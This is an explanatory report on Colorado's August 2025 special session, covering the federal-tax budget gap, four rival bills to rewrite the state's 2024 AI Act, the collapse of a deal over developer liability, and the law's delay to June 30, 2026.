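# Colorado's August 2025 special session and the delay of its AI Act to June 2026

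## Why was the legislature called back, and why was the AI law on the agenda?

Colorado's legislature met for six days in August 2025, mainly to fix the state budget. It also delayed the start of the state's 2024 artificial intelligence law from February 1 to June 30, 2026, but changed nothing else in the law. Lawmakers replaced the law in May 2026, before it had taken effect.

The legislature met in a special session, which is held outside the regular term and may deal only with subjects the governor lists in a proclamation known as the call. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, listed eleven subjects on August 6, 2025. Ten concerned taxes, health care and food aid, and the last concerned the AI law, which Polis had signed reluctantly in May 2024 and had wanted to change ever since.

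### What the 2024 act required

Senate Bill 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act, was the first state law to regulate high-risk AI systems across areas such as hiring, lending and housing, as StateScoop's *Colorado governor calls special session, urging lawmakers to delay AI law* (2025) noted. A system counted as high-risk if it made or substantially influenced consequential decisions, meaning those with a significant effect on someone's access to work, housing, credit, health care, education or similar goods. The law was aimed at algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful different treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful impact on one, that results from the use of an AI system.

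The act divided responsibility between developers, who build, substantially modify or supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. When an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer.

The act required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. According to the official abstract, which appears in Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that followed the act's disclosure rules would receive a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning the law would assume it had been careful unless someone proved otherwise. The rules required developers to tell deployers about a system's limits and risks, and to publish a description of the kinds of systems they had developed and how they managed the risk.

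Deployers had more to do, including running a risk-management program and completing an impact assessment for each system. *SB 25-318* (2025), by the legislature's nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff, describes the assessment as due before deployment, at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Deployers also had to tell people when AI played a part in a decision about them, explain an unfavorable result and offer an appeal. If they discovered that a system had caused discrimination, they had to report it to the state.

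Only the attorney general could enforce the act, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50 (2024). Each violation carried a fine of up to $20,000, and the duties were to begin on February 1, 2026.

### The attempts to change it

On June 13, 2024, within a month of signing the act, Polis published a joint letter with Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the Denver Democrat who had sponsored it (State of Colorado, 2024). They promised revisions that would narrow the definition of AI to the highest-risk systems, focus on developers rather than small companies using other firms' software, and replace advance disclosure with investigation by the attorney general after the fact. Advance disclosure was the act's main instrument, so Rodriguez had agreed to something close to a redesign of his own bill. The three also said they were open to a later start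 date. In its report on the letter, The Colorado Sun (2024) described a special session to make the changes as highly unlikely.

The revision, Rodriguez's Senate Bill 25-318, did not appear until April 28, 2025, nine days before the legislature adjourned. It would have postponed most of the act's requirements to January 1, 2027, tied algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing anti-discrimination statutes, and ended the deployers' duty to report discrimination. It would also have abolished the duty of reasonable care (National Law Review, *Colorado's Historic AI Law Survives Without Delay (So Far)*, 2025). But deployers would have had to tell consumers more than the act required, and to check their systems for breaches of labor and privacy law as well as for discrimination.

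Hardly anyone spoke in favor of SB25-318 at its committee hearing on May 5. The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while bankers and two national technology groups wanted amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). The bankers feared having to notify customers each time a fraud check stopped a card payment. The state AFL-CIO, the labor federation, was neutral. Its lobbyist, Kjersten Forseth, complained that industry had received 90 percent of what it wanted and still could not agree internally.

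They also disagreed about when the law should start. Rodriguez came to the hearing planning to delay the start only until April 14, 2026, while the technology association asked for the end of that year, as reported in The Colorado Sun's *Attempt to tweak Colorado's first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025). Rodriguez then moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely, which kills a bill in Colorado, and the committee agreed 5 to 2.

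Later that day, Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats, including U.S. Senator Michael Bennet, asked legislators to delay the act until January 2027. On May 6, House supporters of the delay tried to add that date to Senate Bill 322, an unrelated bill about the attorney general's office. The bill had to clear a preliminary stage before midnight. A motion to cut off further amendments failed 30–34, and Representative Brianna Titone, the act's House sponsor, talked until 11:59 p.m., by which time the bill was dead. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) describes these events in detail. Titone argued that companies had had plenty of time to prepare and would use any extra time to try to repeal the law.

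In the week the legislature adjourned, KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025) reported that lawmakers were already considering a special session for two reasons. One was the AI act, and the other was the possibility that Congress would cut Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and so upset the state budget.

### How a federal tax law opened a hole in the budget

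The tax cuts in H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, did the immediate damage to Colorado's budget. President Trump signed the bill on July 4, 2025. Colorado calculates its income tax from federal taxable income, the amount left after deductions, so a new federal deduction shrinks what the state can tax. The state also adopts federal changes automatically, which is called rolling conformity. Only four states combine both features for individual income tax, according to the governor's budget director, Ferrandino (2025), in *Tax Policy Impacts from the Federal Reconciliation bill, H.R. 1*. Some of the cuts applied retroactively to January 2025, but the previous fiscal year had already closed, so about eighteen months of losses, roughly $1.2 billion in total, fell in the budget year that began on July 1.

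The state could not have spent all of that money. The Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (TABOR), a 1992 amendment to the state constitution, caps the revenue the state may keep and requires it to refund the excess to taxpayers. Ferrandino's office had expected to exceed the cap by $289 million, so the first $289 million of the loss came out of refunds and the remaining $914 million out of the budget. A $41 million shortfall that was forecast before H.R. 1 brought the total to $955 million, which Ferrandino presented on July 30 and news reports rounded to $1 billion.

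A week later, the governor's office lowered its estimate to $783 million after finding a "math error", according to *Colorado governor calls special legislative session* (2025), a Colorado Sun story carried by The Journal. The legislature's economists put the gap at $692 million in a memo, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *June 2025 Forecast Update with Impacts of H.R. 1* (2025), though the press usually gave their figure as $680 million. Many stories used $750 million, a round number within that range. Polis's office kept referring to a billion-dollar hole even though its own estimate was now more than a fifth below $1 billion.

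The July estimates measured how far the state would fall short of a legal requirement to hold 15 percent of general fund spending in reserve. The legislature's economists expected the reserve to end the year at 10.6 percent if the state took no action. This was a serious problem, but the state was not about to run out of money. The two offices also disagreed about whose tax cuts accounted for most of the lost revenue. Ferrandino's office attributed about 70 percent of it to corporate income tax, while the legislature's staff attributed about 70 percent to individuals.

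The new deficit came from federal tax changes, as The Colorado Sun's *Frequently asked questions — and misunderstandings — about Colorado's special session* (2025) explained. It was separate from the gap of about $1.2 billion that lawmakers had closed in the spring, which had grown out of rising costs and earlier spending decisions. Republicans blamed Democratic overspending and dismissed the session as political theater, but their explanation fits the spring gap, not the new one. Polis argued for acting in August because waiting until February or March would leave lawmakers only three or four months to make a year's cuts.

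### What Polis put in the call

Polis called the session through Executive Order D 2025 009, which legislative leaders attached to their memo to members, Colorado General Assembly's *Special Session Planning* (2025). Seven of the order's eleven items were fiscal. One covered the rules for handling a revenue shortfall, and another would let the state raise cash by selling tax credits. The other five covered business tax provisions, including a break for insurers with regional offices in Colorado and the fee that retailers keep for collecting sales tax. Two health care items covered access to providers that H.R. 1 had barred from federal Medicaid money and the rising price of individual insurance. Another item would let a school-meals fund help pay for food aid.

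The AI item authorized "adjustments and reductions to the fiscal and implementation impacts" of the 2024 act on businesses and on state and local governments. Polis gave two reasons for including it. He wrote that state agencies would need nearly $5 million a year to comply, and would need extra money in the current budget because the act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Time was also short, since the next regular session would not open until January 14, eighteen days before the act took effect.

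The cost argument is weak, because $5 million is less than 1 percent of the $783 million gap. KSJD's *Polis Calls Special Session to Address Budget Crisis, AI Law* (2025) reported that Titone called the argument disingenuous and asked why a law that had cost the state nothing in 2024 had suddenly become expensive. She overstated her case, because legislative analysts had written in the bill's original fiscal note that spending would rise at agencies developing or deploying AI (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Still, the law was aimed mainly at private companies rather than state agencies, and Polis also complained in his order about the costs to business.

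His point about the calendar was stronger. Lawmakers could have passed a simple delay in late January, since a bill can get through both chambers in three days. But companies and agencies would have had to prepare for February without knowing whether the date would hold, and eighteen days was very little time for a rewrite that had already failed once.

Courts require each bill in a special session to have a "rational nexus", or reasonable connection, to an item that the governor has listed. Polis had mentioned both simpler requirements and a later start for the AI law, and his wording was broad enough for lawmakers to introduce four AI bills, ranging from a rewrite to a repeal. Each member could request one bill, and the deadline was noon on August 8, two days after the call.

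### Was the session really about AI?

Governor Polis would have had reason to call lawmakers back even if the AI act had never existed. Two separate offices, one of them answerable to the legislature, found a budget gap of around $700 million or more, and Polis could not end tax breaks without a vote of the legislature. Some coverage suggested that the budget was a convenient occasion for weakening the AI law. On July 23, two weeks before the call, Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Gov. Polis Eyes Special Session To Water Down AI Law* (2025) reported that Trump's tax law had given the governor a chance to weaken it. The report is good evidence that this opportunity was visible early, but poor evidence that AI was the cause of the session, since it also said Polis was considering a session in response to the federal law. By the opening day, Bloomberg Law's reporters were calling the federal cuts the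 overriding reason for the session.

The AI Act had been a reason for a special session since May, two months before H.R. 1 became law, and Polis had already asked in writing for a delay, so the AI item was not an afterthought. Summit Daily News' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis calls legislature back for special session* (2025) described it as unrelated to the federal law, and the order connects the two only through the general need to save money.

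Polis also added AI to the agenda against the wishes of Rodriguez, who controlled the Senate calendar and was best placed to block it. Rodriguez told Axios (*Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session*, 2025) that he did not want to debate AI in August at all. He argued that the subject would be "distracting" and too "messy" for a short session, and that opponents who asked for changes really wanted to kill his policy. He called their demands "much ado about nothing", which is hard to reconcile with the letter he had signed fourteen months earlier. His practical objection was stronger. He had said that summer that he did not know how the legislature could pass an AI bill in three days. Polis replied that it was important to make changes sooner rather than later. The session was called because of the budget, and AI was on the agenda because the governor had long wanted to change the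 act.

Lawmakers passed tax measures worth nearly $250 million for the year. Two days after they adjourned, Polis announced about $250 million in spending cuts and transfers and a plan to draw $325 million from the reserve, which would fall from 15 percent of the general fund to about 13 (Brumer, 2025, *Governor Polis Orders Spending Cuts Following Special Legislative Session*). By March 2026 the state faced another $1 billion deficit, which *Why Colorado is facing a massive budget deficit* (Axios, 2026) attributed to both revenue and spending.

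## What did the four competing AI bills propose?

Lawmakers introduced four AI bills on August 21, 2025, the first day of the special session. Three would have repealed and replaced the 2024 act, while the fourth would have kept it but applied it to far fewer decisions and organizations.

Articles from before the session identify the bills by their draft numbers, which can mislead readers. For example, "House Bill 25B-4" in Colorado Newsline's *At least 4 bills to reform sweeping AI law expected* is the Republican bill that became HB 25B-1009, not Senate Bill 25B-004 (SB 4), the bill that passed.

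| Bill | Draft number | Sponsors | Approach | Duties start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 4 | 25B-17 | Rodriguez, Titone, Bacon (Democrats) | Replace the 2024 act with disclosure rules | February 1, 2026 | Passed as a delay to June 30, 2026 |
| HB 25B-1008 | 25B-13 | Lindstedt, Carter, Amabile (Democrats), Frizell (Republican) | Rely on existing consumer and anti-discrimination law, plus chatbot notices | January 1, 2027 | Cut to a delay, died in the House |
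| HB 25B-1009 | 25B-4 | Weinberg (Republican) | Keep the 2024 act for employment and public safety | August 1, 2027 | Died in committee |
| SB 25B-008 | 25B-12 | Baisley (Republican) | Repeal the act and affirm that discrimination law covers any technology | January 1, 2026 | Died in committee |

### SB 4, the "Sunshine Act"

Rodriguez and Titone, the 2024 act's sponsors, introduced SB 4, the *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act*, with House assistant majority leader Jennifer Bacon. It would have abolished the 2024 act's duties of care, assessment and reporting. Companies would instead have had to tell people when they used a system to help make important decisions, and what personal information the system used.

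The bill covered more systems than the act did. A system only had to inform or influence a decision, even if not substantially, and it did not have to be AI in the usual sense. Any process that used statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation could count. The sponsors listed seventeen exclusions, including spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets that only organize data.

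Developers would have had to analyze the risk that their systems would violate consumer protection or anti-discrimination law. They would also have had to give deployers that analysis and describe what they had done about the risk. Deployers would have had most of the duties toward the public.

Suppose a hospital uses a vendor's software to rank applicants for a nursing job. Before ranking an applicant, the hospital would have had to notify her in plain language that it was using the software. The notice would have named the developer, the product and its version number, and explained at what stage of hiring the software was used. If the hospital also interviewed her through a chatbot, it would have had to tell her that she was dealing with generative AI.

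The hospital then rejects her. Within thirty days of using the system, it would have had to give her a list of the kinds of personal information the system had collected or inferred about her, with their sources. It would also have had to list the twenty personal characteristics that most influenced the system's output, or all of them if there were fewer than twenty. The bill defined these characteristics broadly, including her health, finances, reliability and movements, as well as inferences from a group she belonged to. Successful applicants would have received the same lists, whereas the 2024 act required an explanation only when a decision went against someone.

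She might learn from the list that the software had counted a gap in employment that never happened. The bill gave her the right to see the data and correct it, but it did not require the hospital to reconsider her application or explain whether each of the twenty characteristics had helped or hurt her. It also dropped the appeal that the 2024 act would have given her.

She could not have sued the hospital for failing to send the lists, because SB 4 created no private right to sue. A violation would have been an unfair or deceptive trade practice, which the state would have had to pursue. Unlike the 2024 act, SB 4 did not reserve enforcement to the attorney general, so district attorneys could probably have brought cases too. She would have kept her existing rights under anti-discrimination law, and the bill's greatest practical value to her was probably that the lists might have given her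 evidence for a discrimination claim that she could hardly have obtained otherwise.

SB 4 would also have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for violations of law that a system's use had facilitated, so an injured person could collect all the damages from either one. Its sponsors had otherwise conceded a good deal. The bill included three changes that the lawyer David Stauss had expected civil society groups to accept: the loss of the appeal, a weaker duty of care and an end to reports of discrimination to the attorney general. Stauss described his expectations to Andrews (2025) before the session, in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*.

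The sponsors kept February 1, 2026, as the start date for the main disclosure duties, but the bill's title already referred to measures "effective no later than June 30, 2026". Lawmakers later postponed the 2024 act to that date.

### HB 25B-1008, the rival Democratic bill

Representatives William Lindstedt and Michael Carter and Senator Judy Amabile, all Democrats, sponsored HB 25B-1008 with Republican Senator Lisa Frizell. Axios' *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session* described it as led by moderate Democrats, and Lindstedt called it a "middle ground" between protecting consumers and protecting the state's innovative economy. SB 4's supporters considered HB 25B-1008 too favorable to industry. In the ACLU of Colorado's *Coloradans Announce AI Sunshine Act to Protect Communities from Tech Discrimination*, they attacked a "Big Tech Immunity Act", evidently meaning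 this bill.

The original text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1008* would have repealed the 2024 act's requirements ninety days after the session, in late November 2025. The bill's new, much lighter duties would have begun in January 2027, leaving more than a year with neither set of rules in force. Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of ‘non-human’ nature* (2025) incorrectly reported that the bill would postpone the 2024 act to January 1, 2027.

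Under those duties, a deployer had to tell people at the start of an interaction if they were dealing with an AI system that would help decide whether they got a job, a loan, housing or another service covered by the 2024 act. For chatbots in general, the developer had to disclose that the consumer was talking to AI only if the consumer asked. Neither duty applied where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonable person.

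The hospital would therefore have owed the rejected nurse a notice if a chatbot had interviewed her, but not if software had only ranked her résumé, because that software never interacted with her. The bill also would not have given her a right to see or correct her data.

For everything else, the bill relied on two existing laws, the Colorado Consumer Protection Act and the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. Only the attorney general could enforce the AI provisions under the consumer law, and a court could order a company to stop a practice, give up the money it had made or compensate the people it had harmed. The bill created no new right to sue, but it expressly preserved people's existing rights, although Axios reported that it would limit individual lawsuits.

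"Immunity" was therefore inaccurate, because the bill provided that designing or developing an AI system could be a basis for liability under the anti-discrimination law. Its official summary described a right to file a complaint against a developer with the state's civil rights division. Contractors selling AI products to public agencies would have had to cover the agencies' costs if the products broke the rules. But the provision on discrimination applied only "to the extent that a violation" of existing law "can be established", so a complainant might still have had to show that laws written for employers and landlords applied to a software vendor. The bill also would not have required any company to look for discrimination before it occurred.

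The bill passed its first committee on August 21 only because of Republican votes. The House Business Affairs and Labor Committee approved it 8 to 5, with all five Republicans and three of the eight Democrats in favor, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2025). The next day, the House Appropriations Committee replaced the entire text with a delay of the 2024 act to October 1, 2026.

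Lindstedt asked for the later date. Wilson reports in *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law* that Lindstedt argued a special session was a difficult place for the discussion and that lawmakers should return to it in the regular session. Carter, who sat on the Aurora school board, added that the district expected to spend $1.5 million complying with the act. An October start would let schools prepare over the summer.

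Titone proposed May 2026 instead, but lost 3 to 8. She wanted the deadline to fall at the end of the regular session because she thought opponents with more time would leave the negotiations, or as she put it, "cut the rope and run away". The committee then approved the October date 8 to 3.

The House gave the shortened bill preliminary approval on August 24 but postponed the final vote on August 25, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 25B-1008* (2025). By then Rodriguez had turned SB 4 into a delay bill too, so the House no longer needed its own. HB 25B-1008 died in the House when the session ended on August 26.

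### HB 25B-1009, a narrower version of the act

A bill from Representative Ron Weinberg, a Loveland Republican, would have kept the 2024 act's duties but limited them to decisions about employment and public safety. It had no Senate sponsor. People seeking a loan, an apartment, insurance or medical care would have lost the act's protection. "Public safety" was not one of the eight areas in the 2024 act, and Weinberg did not define it, so the bill might have extended the act to some police uses of AI.

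The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1009* matches the details that newspapers had reported from a draft. The duties would have started on August 1, 2027. The bill would have exempted businesses with either fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue, so a company with 240 employees and $500 million in revenue would have had no duties under the act. It would also have exempted cities, counties and special districts with fewer than 100,000 residents, so only the eleven largest counties would have been covered, according to The Denver Gazette's *Amend or repeal?*

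These exemptions applied to developers as well as deployers, which could have caused trouble for employers still covered by the act. A large hospital, for example, would have had to complete an impact assessment of its hiring software. But if it had bought the software from a start-up with fewer than 250 employees, the start-up would not have had to supply the documents the hospital needed for the assessment.

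The bill never received a real debate. Weinberg presented it to the House Business Affairs and Labor Committee on August 21 and asked members to kill it by postponing it indefinitely. They agreed 8 to 4, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB25B-1009* (2025), and Republicans cast all four no votes.

### SB 25B-008, repeal with a statement of principle

*Senate Bill 25B-008*, sponsored by Senator Mark Baisley, a Woodland Park Republican, would have repealed the 2024 act and replaced it with a rule that every ban on discrimination in Colorado law applies whether or not a person uses software, AI or any other technology to discriminate. It would not have required companies to test their systems or tell anyone about them.

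Baisley presented this rule as a clarification of existing law. If so, it would have changed little for the hospital, which already had to obey anti-discrimination law when hiring. The clause on technology companies was more significant. It would have made creators and distributors of a technology liable only if they intentionally took part in discrimination, directed it or knowingly helped. A vendor whose software accidentally screened out older nurses would not have been liable under the bill. But the clause limited liability only under the new law, so its effect on claims under older statutes was unclear.

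MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado’s AI Law* noted that Baisley was running for governor and had submitted the text to the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, as a model for other states. The firm suggested that the proposal was more a "show bill" than a serious attempt to pass a law in a Democratic-controlled legislature.

The Denver Gazette had also predicted that Rodriguez could use his power as majority leader to send AI bills to unfriendly committees. SB 4 went to the Senate's business and technology committee, while SB 25B-008 went to the State, Veterans, and Military Affairs Committee, which killed it 3 to 2 on August 21. The hearing took eleven minutes, according to the times in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). Three days later, Baisley tried and failed to add SB 25B-008's text to SB 4 on the Senate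 floor.

### What the bills disagreed about

Lawmakers disagreed about which systems to cover partly because nobody was sure which ones the 2024 act covered. Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025) reports that state agencies had come to different conclusions about their own software. The Judicial Department believed that the act covered the system that assigns risk scores to people on probation. It asked for seven positions to handle the work, and the legislature's budget committee gave it half a position. SB 4 would have settled many such doubts by covering almost any system that scored people. Weinberg's bill would have settled some of them by removing whole areas of life from the act, but it would have created a new doubt for government departments, which would have had to decide whether their software affected "public safety."

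The two Democratic bills differed most over what people should be told. At a rally for SB 4, Bacon said that people should know "if technology is used to make major decisions" about their lives. Lindstedt's bill met that standard only when people interacted directly with the technology, but much of the software the 2024 act targeted runs where they don't see it.

The hardest disagreement was over who should pay for harm. Stauss told Andrews that the spring rewrite had failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who was responsible for a system after its release. Weinberg's bill kept the act's state fines, Baisley's protected vendors that had not meant to discriminate, and Lindstedt's left the question to existing law. Titone thought developers had "the ultimate responsibility for what their AI does". Only SB 4 would have let an injured person collect from a vendor whose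 customer had used its system to discriminate.

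## Why did the deal collapse, and how did a rewrite become a delay?

Lawmakers abandoned the rewrite because they could not agree on how much a software company should owe when a customer used its AI system to break the law. On Sunday night, August 24, 2025, leading Democrats thought they had a compromise. By the end of Monday it had collapsed, and Rodriguez had replaced the whole text of SB 4 with a later start date for the 2024 act.

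### A bill stuck in committee

The Senate's business and technology committee amended SB 4 on Thursday, August 21, and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. The changes, printed in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), addressed several complaints. They exempted banks' anti-fraud tools, a concern for bankers in May, and developers who let anyone freely use and modify every part of their systems. The changes also let public agencies send people to the open-records process instead of giving them some of the required information. The committee did not change the liability clause.

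The bill then stalled. Democrats held four of the seven seats on Appropriations, and one of them, Jeff Bridges of Greenwood Village, appeared to oppose the bill. On Saturday Rodriguez replaced Bridges and changed the committee's balance to five Democrats and two Republicans. The Colorado Sun called it highly unusual to change a committee mid-session, especially to pass a single bill.

The Appropriations Committee approved SB 4 on Sunday by 4 to 3. Judy Amabile, a sponsor of the rival HB 25B-1008, was the only Democrat to vote no. She said she feared that lawmakers were rushing into unintended consequences. Senator Mike Weissman said he voted yes to let negotiations continue. With a third Republican on the committee, the bill would almost certainly have failed even without Bridges.

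The committee also moved the start of SB 4's disclosure duties from February 1 to May 1, 2026. Rodriguez said he needed time to find out which government agencies used AI and how. The change brought him closer to Polis and the technology companies, who wanted more time. In May he had proposed a short delay, so The Colorado Sun overstated the shift when it described him as having been "wholly opposed" to one.

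Another change exempted the courts' tools for assessing people on probation. The committee also added about $2.7 million for the courts and three other parts of state government to carry out the bill that year. The rewrite would therefore have reduced, but not eliminated, the cost to the state that Polis had complained about.

### Who would have paid

Colorado uses proportionate fault in most injury cases, so each defendant pays only for its own share of the blame. Under SB 4's joint and several liability, either the developer or the deployer could have had to pay all of the damages.

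Suppose the rejected nurse proves that the hospital's hiring software led to unlawful discrimination. A court awards her $100,000 and finds the hospital 80 percent at fault and the software vendor 20 percent.

| | Proportionate fault | SB 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most she can collect from the vendor | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Most she can collect from the hospital | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Total if the hospital is bankrupt and pays nothing | $20,000 | $100,000 |

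The nurse could never collect more than $100,000 in total. A vendor that paid the full amount could try to recover $80,000 from the hospital. If the hospital was bankrupt, the vendor would bear that loss, whereas under proportionate fault the nurse would bear it.

The clause did more than change how defendants shared the damages. As amended on Thursday, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) would have made a developer liable for any violation of law "facilitated" by a deployer's use of its system, without requiring the injured person to show that the developer had been careless. Read literally, the clause could have made a vendor pay the full $100,000 even if the court found the hospital entirely to blame.

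The developer had a defense if the deployer had misused the system. The developer had to show that the misuse caused the violation and that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. It also had to show either that it had neither intended nor been able to foresee the misuse, or that its disclosures to the deployer had specifically ruled it out. For example, a vendor might have escaped liability if the hospital had used staff-scheduling software to choose whom to hire, against the vendor's written terms. The vendor would have had no such defense if its hiring software discriminated when used as intended.

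### What changed on Sunday

*Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, from the business news site The Sum & Substance, traces the collapse to an amendment that Rodriguez introduced late on Sunday. It reports that the amendment would have created joint and several liability and removed a safe harbor (protection from liability) that was in the original bill.

The first part of this account is wrong. Joint and several liability was in SB 4 from the start, and Colorado General Assembly staff had listed it in the summary of an early draft. The second part is closer to the truth, because the amendment deleted the misuse defense. But it put three conditions in its place. A developer would have shared a deployer's liability only if:

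- the deployer had used the system for its intended or advertised purpose;
- the deployer had used it in a way that the developer intended or could reasonably have anticipated; and
- the deployer had not materially altered the system's output by supplying data that involved its own judgment.

The amendment also expressly allowed a company that had paid damages to recover a share from the other company, and required the jury or judge to assign each company a percentage of fault.

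In some ways these terms were better for developers. Under the original clause, a developer had to prove that the deployer had misused the system and that the developer had tried to stop the misuse. The new wording dropped the second requirement, and the injured person would probably have had to prove that the deployer had used the system properly. But a developer would still have been liable for all the damages when its product worked as sold and broke the law.

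The Senate adopted the amendment on Sunday, but a few hours later, before adjourning, it voted 35–0 on Rodriguez's own motion to record that the amendment had not passed. The bill awaiting a final vote on Monday therefore contained the original liability clause and misuse defense. The Senate journal records no reason for the reversal. Rodriguez may have wanted to calm the companies or expected negotiators to agree on different wording. The amendment may have hardened the opposition, but it was no longer part of the bill when the deal collapsed.

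### A deal without the largest companies

Democratic leaders told their colleagues on Sunday night that they had the framework of an agreement. According to Wilson, in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law*, it would have simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. One of Sunday's surviving amendments fits this description. Instead of sending everyone a list of the twenty most influential characteristics, deployers would have had to explain the main ones to people who asked within ninety days.

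Rodriguez told reporters that night, "There's no deal yet", although he later said that negotiators had reached one. House Democrats who opposed HB 25B-1008 already expected the agreement to make the bill unnecessary, so they let it through a preliminary vote without debate.

Consumer advocates, unions, educators and some businesses, including some technology companies, supported the deal. But The Colorado Sun reported on Sunday that the terms affecting the largest companies were still unsettled, and that those companies complained of being cut out of the talks. So the companies with the most to lose from the liability clause had never accepted the deal, though they were later accused of breaking it.

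By Monday morning the agreement was collapsing, mainly over liability, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". He said the industry had decided overnight it would rather return to the 2024 act. Titone said technology companies had called liability a "non-starter" and demanded an unreasonable amount of influence over the drafting.

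The companies described the problem differently. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software makers, said the proposed deal "fell short" and called for clearer and more practical rules for high-risk AI. Technology leaders warned that developers would leave for other states because no other state had such a liability provision. Joint and several liability is an old rule that some states still use in ordinary injury cases, but a law applying it specifically to AI developers and their customers would have been new.

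Objections also came from outside the technology industry. Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said the liability system some groups wanted would have increased legal risks "for all businesses". Public bodies objected too, according to The Sum & Substance. Rodriguez may have won over some businesses, but he was wrong to suggest that business as a whole had accepted the deal.

Both sides' accounts can be partly true. The largest companies could have been left out of the talks and also unwilling to accept liability on any terms consumer advocates would support. Negotiators did not release the details on Sunday night, so it is hard to judge how much liability the companies rejected.

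The industry's objections could stop the bill only because enough Democratic senators shared them or gave in to them. SB 4 needed 18 votes in the 35-member Senate, and Democrats held 23 seats, so it could pass with five Democrats opposed even if every Republican voted no. The Sum & Substance reports that the sponsors saw no way to pass it in the Senate, which implies that they expected to lose at least six Democrats. Amabile had already voted no in committee, and Bridges had appeared to oppose it too.

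### Rodriguez gives up the rewrite

After more talks on Monday afternoon, Rodriguez proposed an amendment that deleted the entire text of SB 4 and changed the start date of the 2024 act to June 30, 2026. He told the Senate that it had become "impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone". Senators adopted the amendment 34–0 and passed the bill 32–2.

Legislative leaders could not end the session until they had resolved the AI question, and if they did nothing, the act would take effect on February 1. The House also still had HB 25B-1008, which would have delayed the act until October. Rodriguez's amendment made the delay three months shorter than that bill would have. Some Democrats defended the amendment for that reason, although Rodriguez did not give it as his own.

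Titone took her name off the bill on Monday night. "I'm not going to support kicking the can down the road," she said, and she urged colleagues to vote against the delay. Bacon remained the House sponsor and asked lawmakers to use the extra time to solve the problem. Despite her anger, Titone thought the negotiators had come closer to an agreement than ever.

The supporters of HB 25B-1008 were happier. Lindstedt called a delay "extremely prudent", and Carter said lawmakers needed "some breathing room". School boards and school executives also welcomed the extra time, saying they could not afford to comply by February.

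### Why June 30?

The most likely explanation for the June 30 date is the deadline in SB 4's original title. Colorado's constitution requires a bill's title to express its subject clearly, and June 30 was the latest date the original title allowed. This is an inference, since Rodriguez did not explain the choice in his reported remarks. The sponsors may have written the title that way to stop opponents from turning the bill into a longer delay.

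The date also suited the legislative calendar. The 2026 regular session would end in mid-May, so lawmakers could use all of it to negotiate and still finish about seven weeks before the act took effect.

The House had earlier supported October 1 only for HB 25B-1008, as the bill titles in the Colorado House of Representatives' *House Calendar* (2025) for August 26 confirm. The House never changed the date in SB 4.

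### What lawmakers enacted

The final act replaced "February 1, 2026" with "June 30, 2026" in twenty places. It also made a few small wording changes, such as "adopted" for "promulgated", but it changed no duty, definition, exemption or penalty. The Colorado General Assembly kept the original title, which refers to increasing "transparency for algorithmic systems", although the act postponed disclosure rules. The delay was 149 days, or about five months, although some accounts say four.

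The bill's last stages produced several different vote counts:

| Date | Vote on SB 4 | Result | Who voted no |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 25 | Senate passes the delay | 32–2 | Hinrichsen (Democrat), Liston (Republican) |
| August 26 | House passes it with an amendment | 48–14 | Twelve Democrats, two Republicans |
| August 26 | Senate accepts the House amendment | 31–1 | Bridges (Democrat) |
| August 26 | Senate passes the amended bill | 29–3 | Bridges, Cutter, Hinrichsen (Democrats) |

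The House amendment was minor. The version that legislative clerks prepared after Monday's Senate vote still mentioned making and reducing an appropriation in its title, although Rodriguez had deleted all the spending. The enacted title drops those words, and the provisions are unchanged.

The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the House Democrats who voted no objected to the delay itself. Titone argued that large technology companies did not want to compromise or accept any responsibility, and other Democrats complained that the legislature was letting industry lobbyists bully it.

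The newspaper gave the same explanation for the senators, but it does not fit Bridges well. On Monday he praised the negotiators' progress, said the delay "buys us that time" and voted for it. On Tuesday he voted against both the House amendment and the final bill. Cutter also switched from yes to no, while Hinrichsen voted against passage both times. The journal records their votes but not their reasons. Liston, the only Republican senator to vote no on Monday, was absent on Tuesday, so all three final no votes in the Senate came from Democrats.

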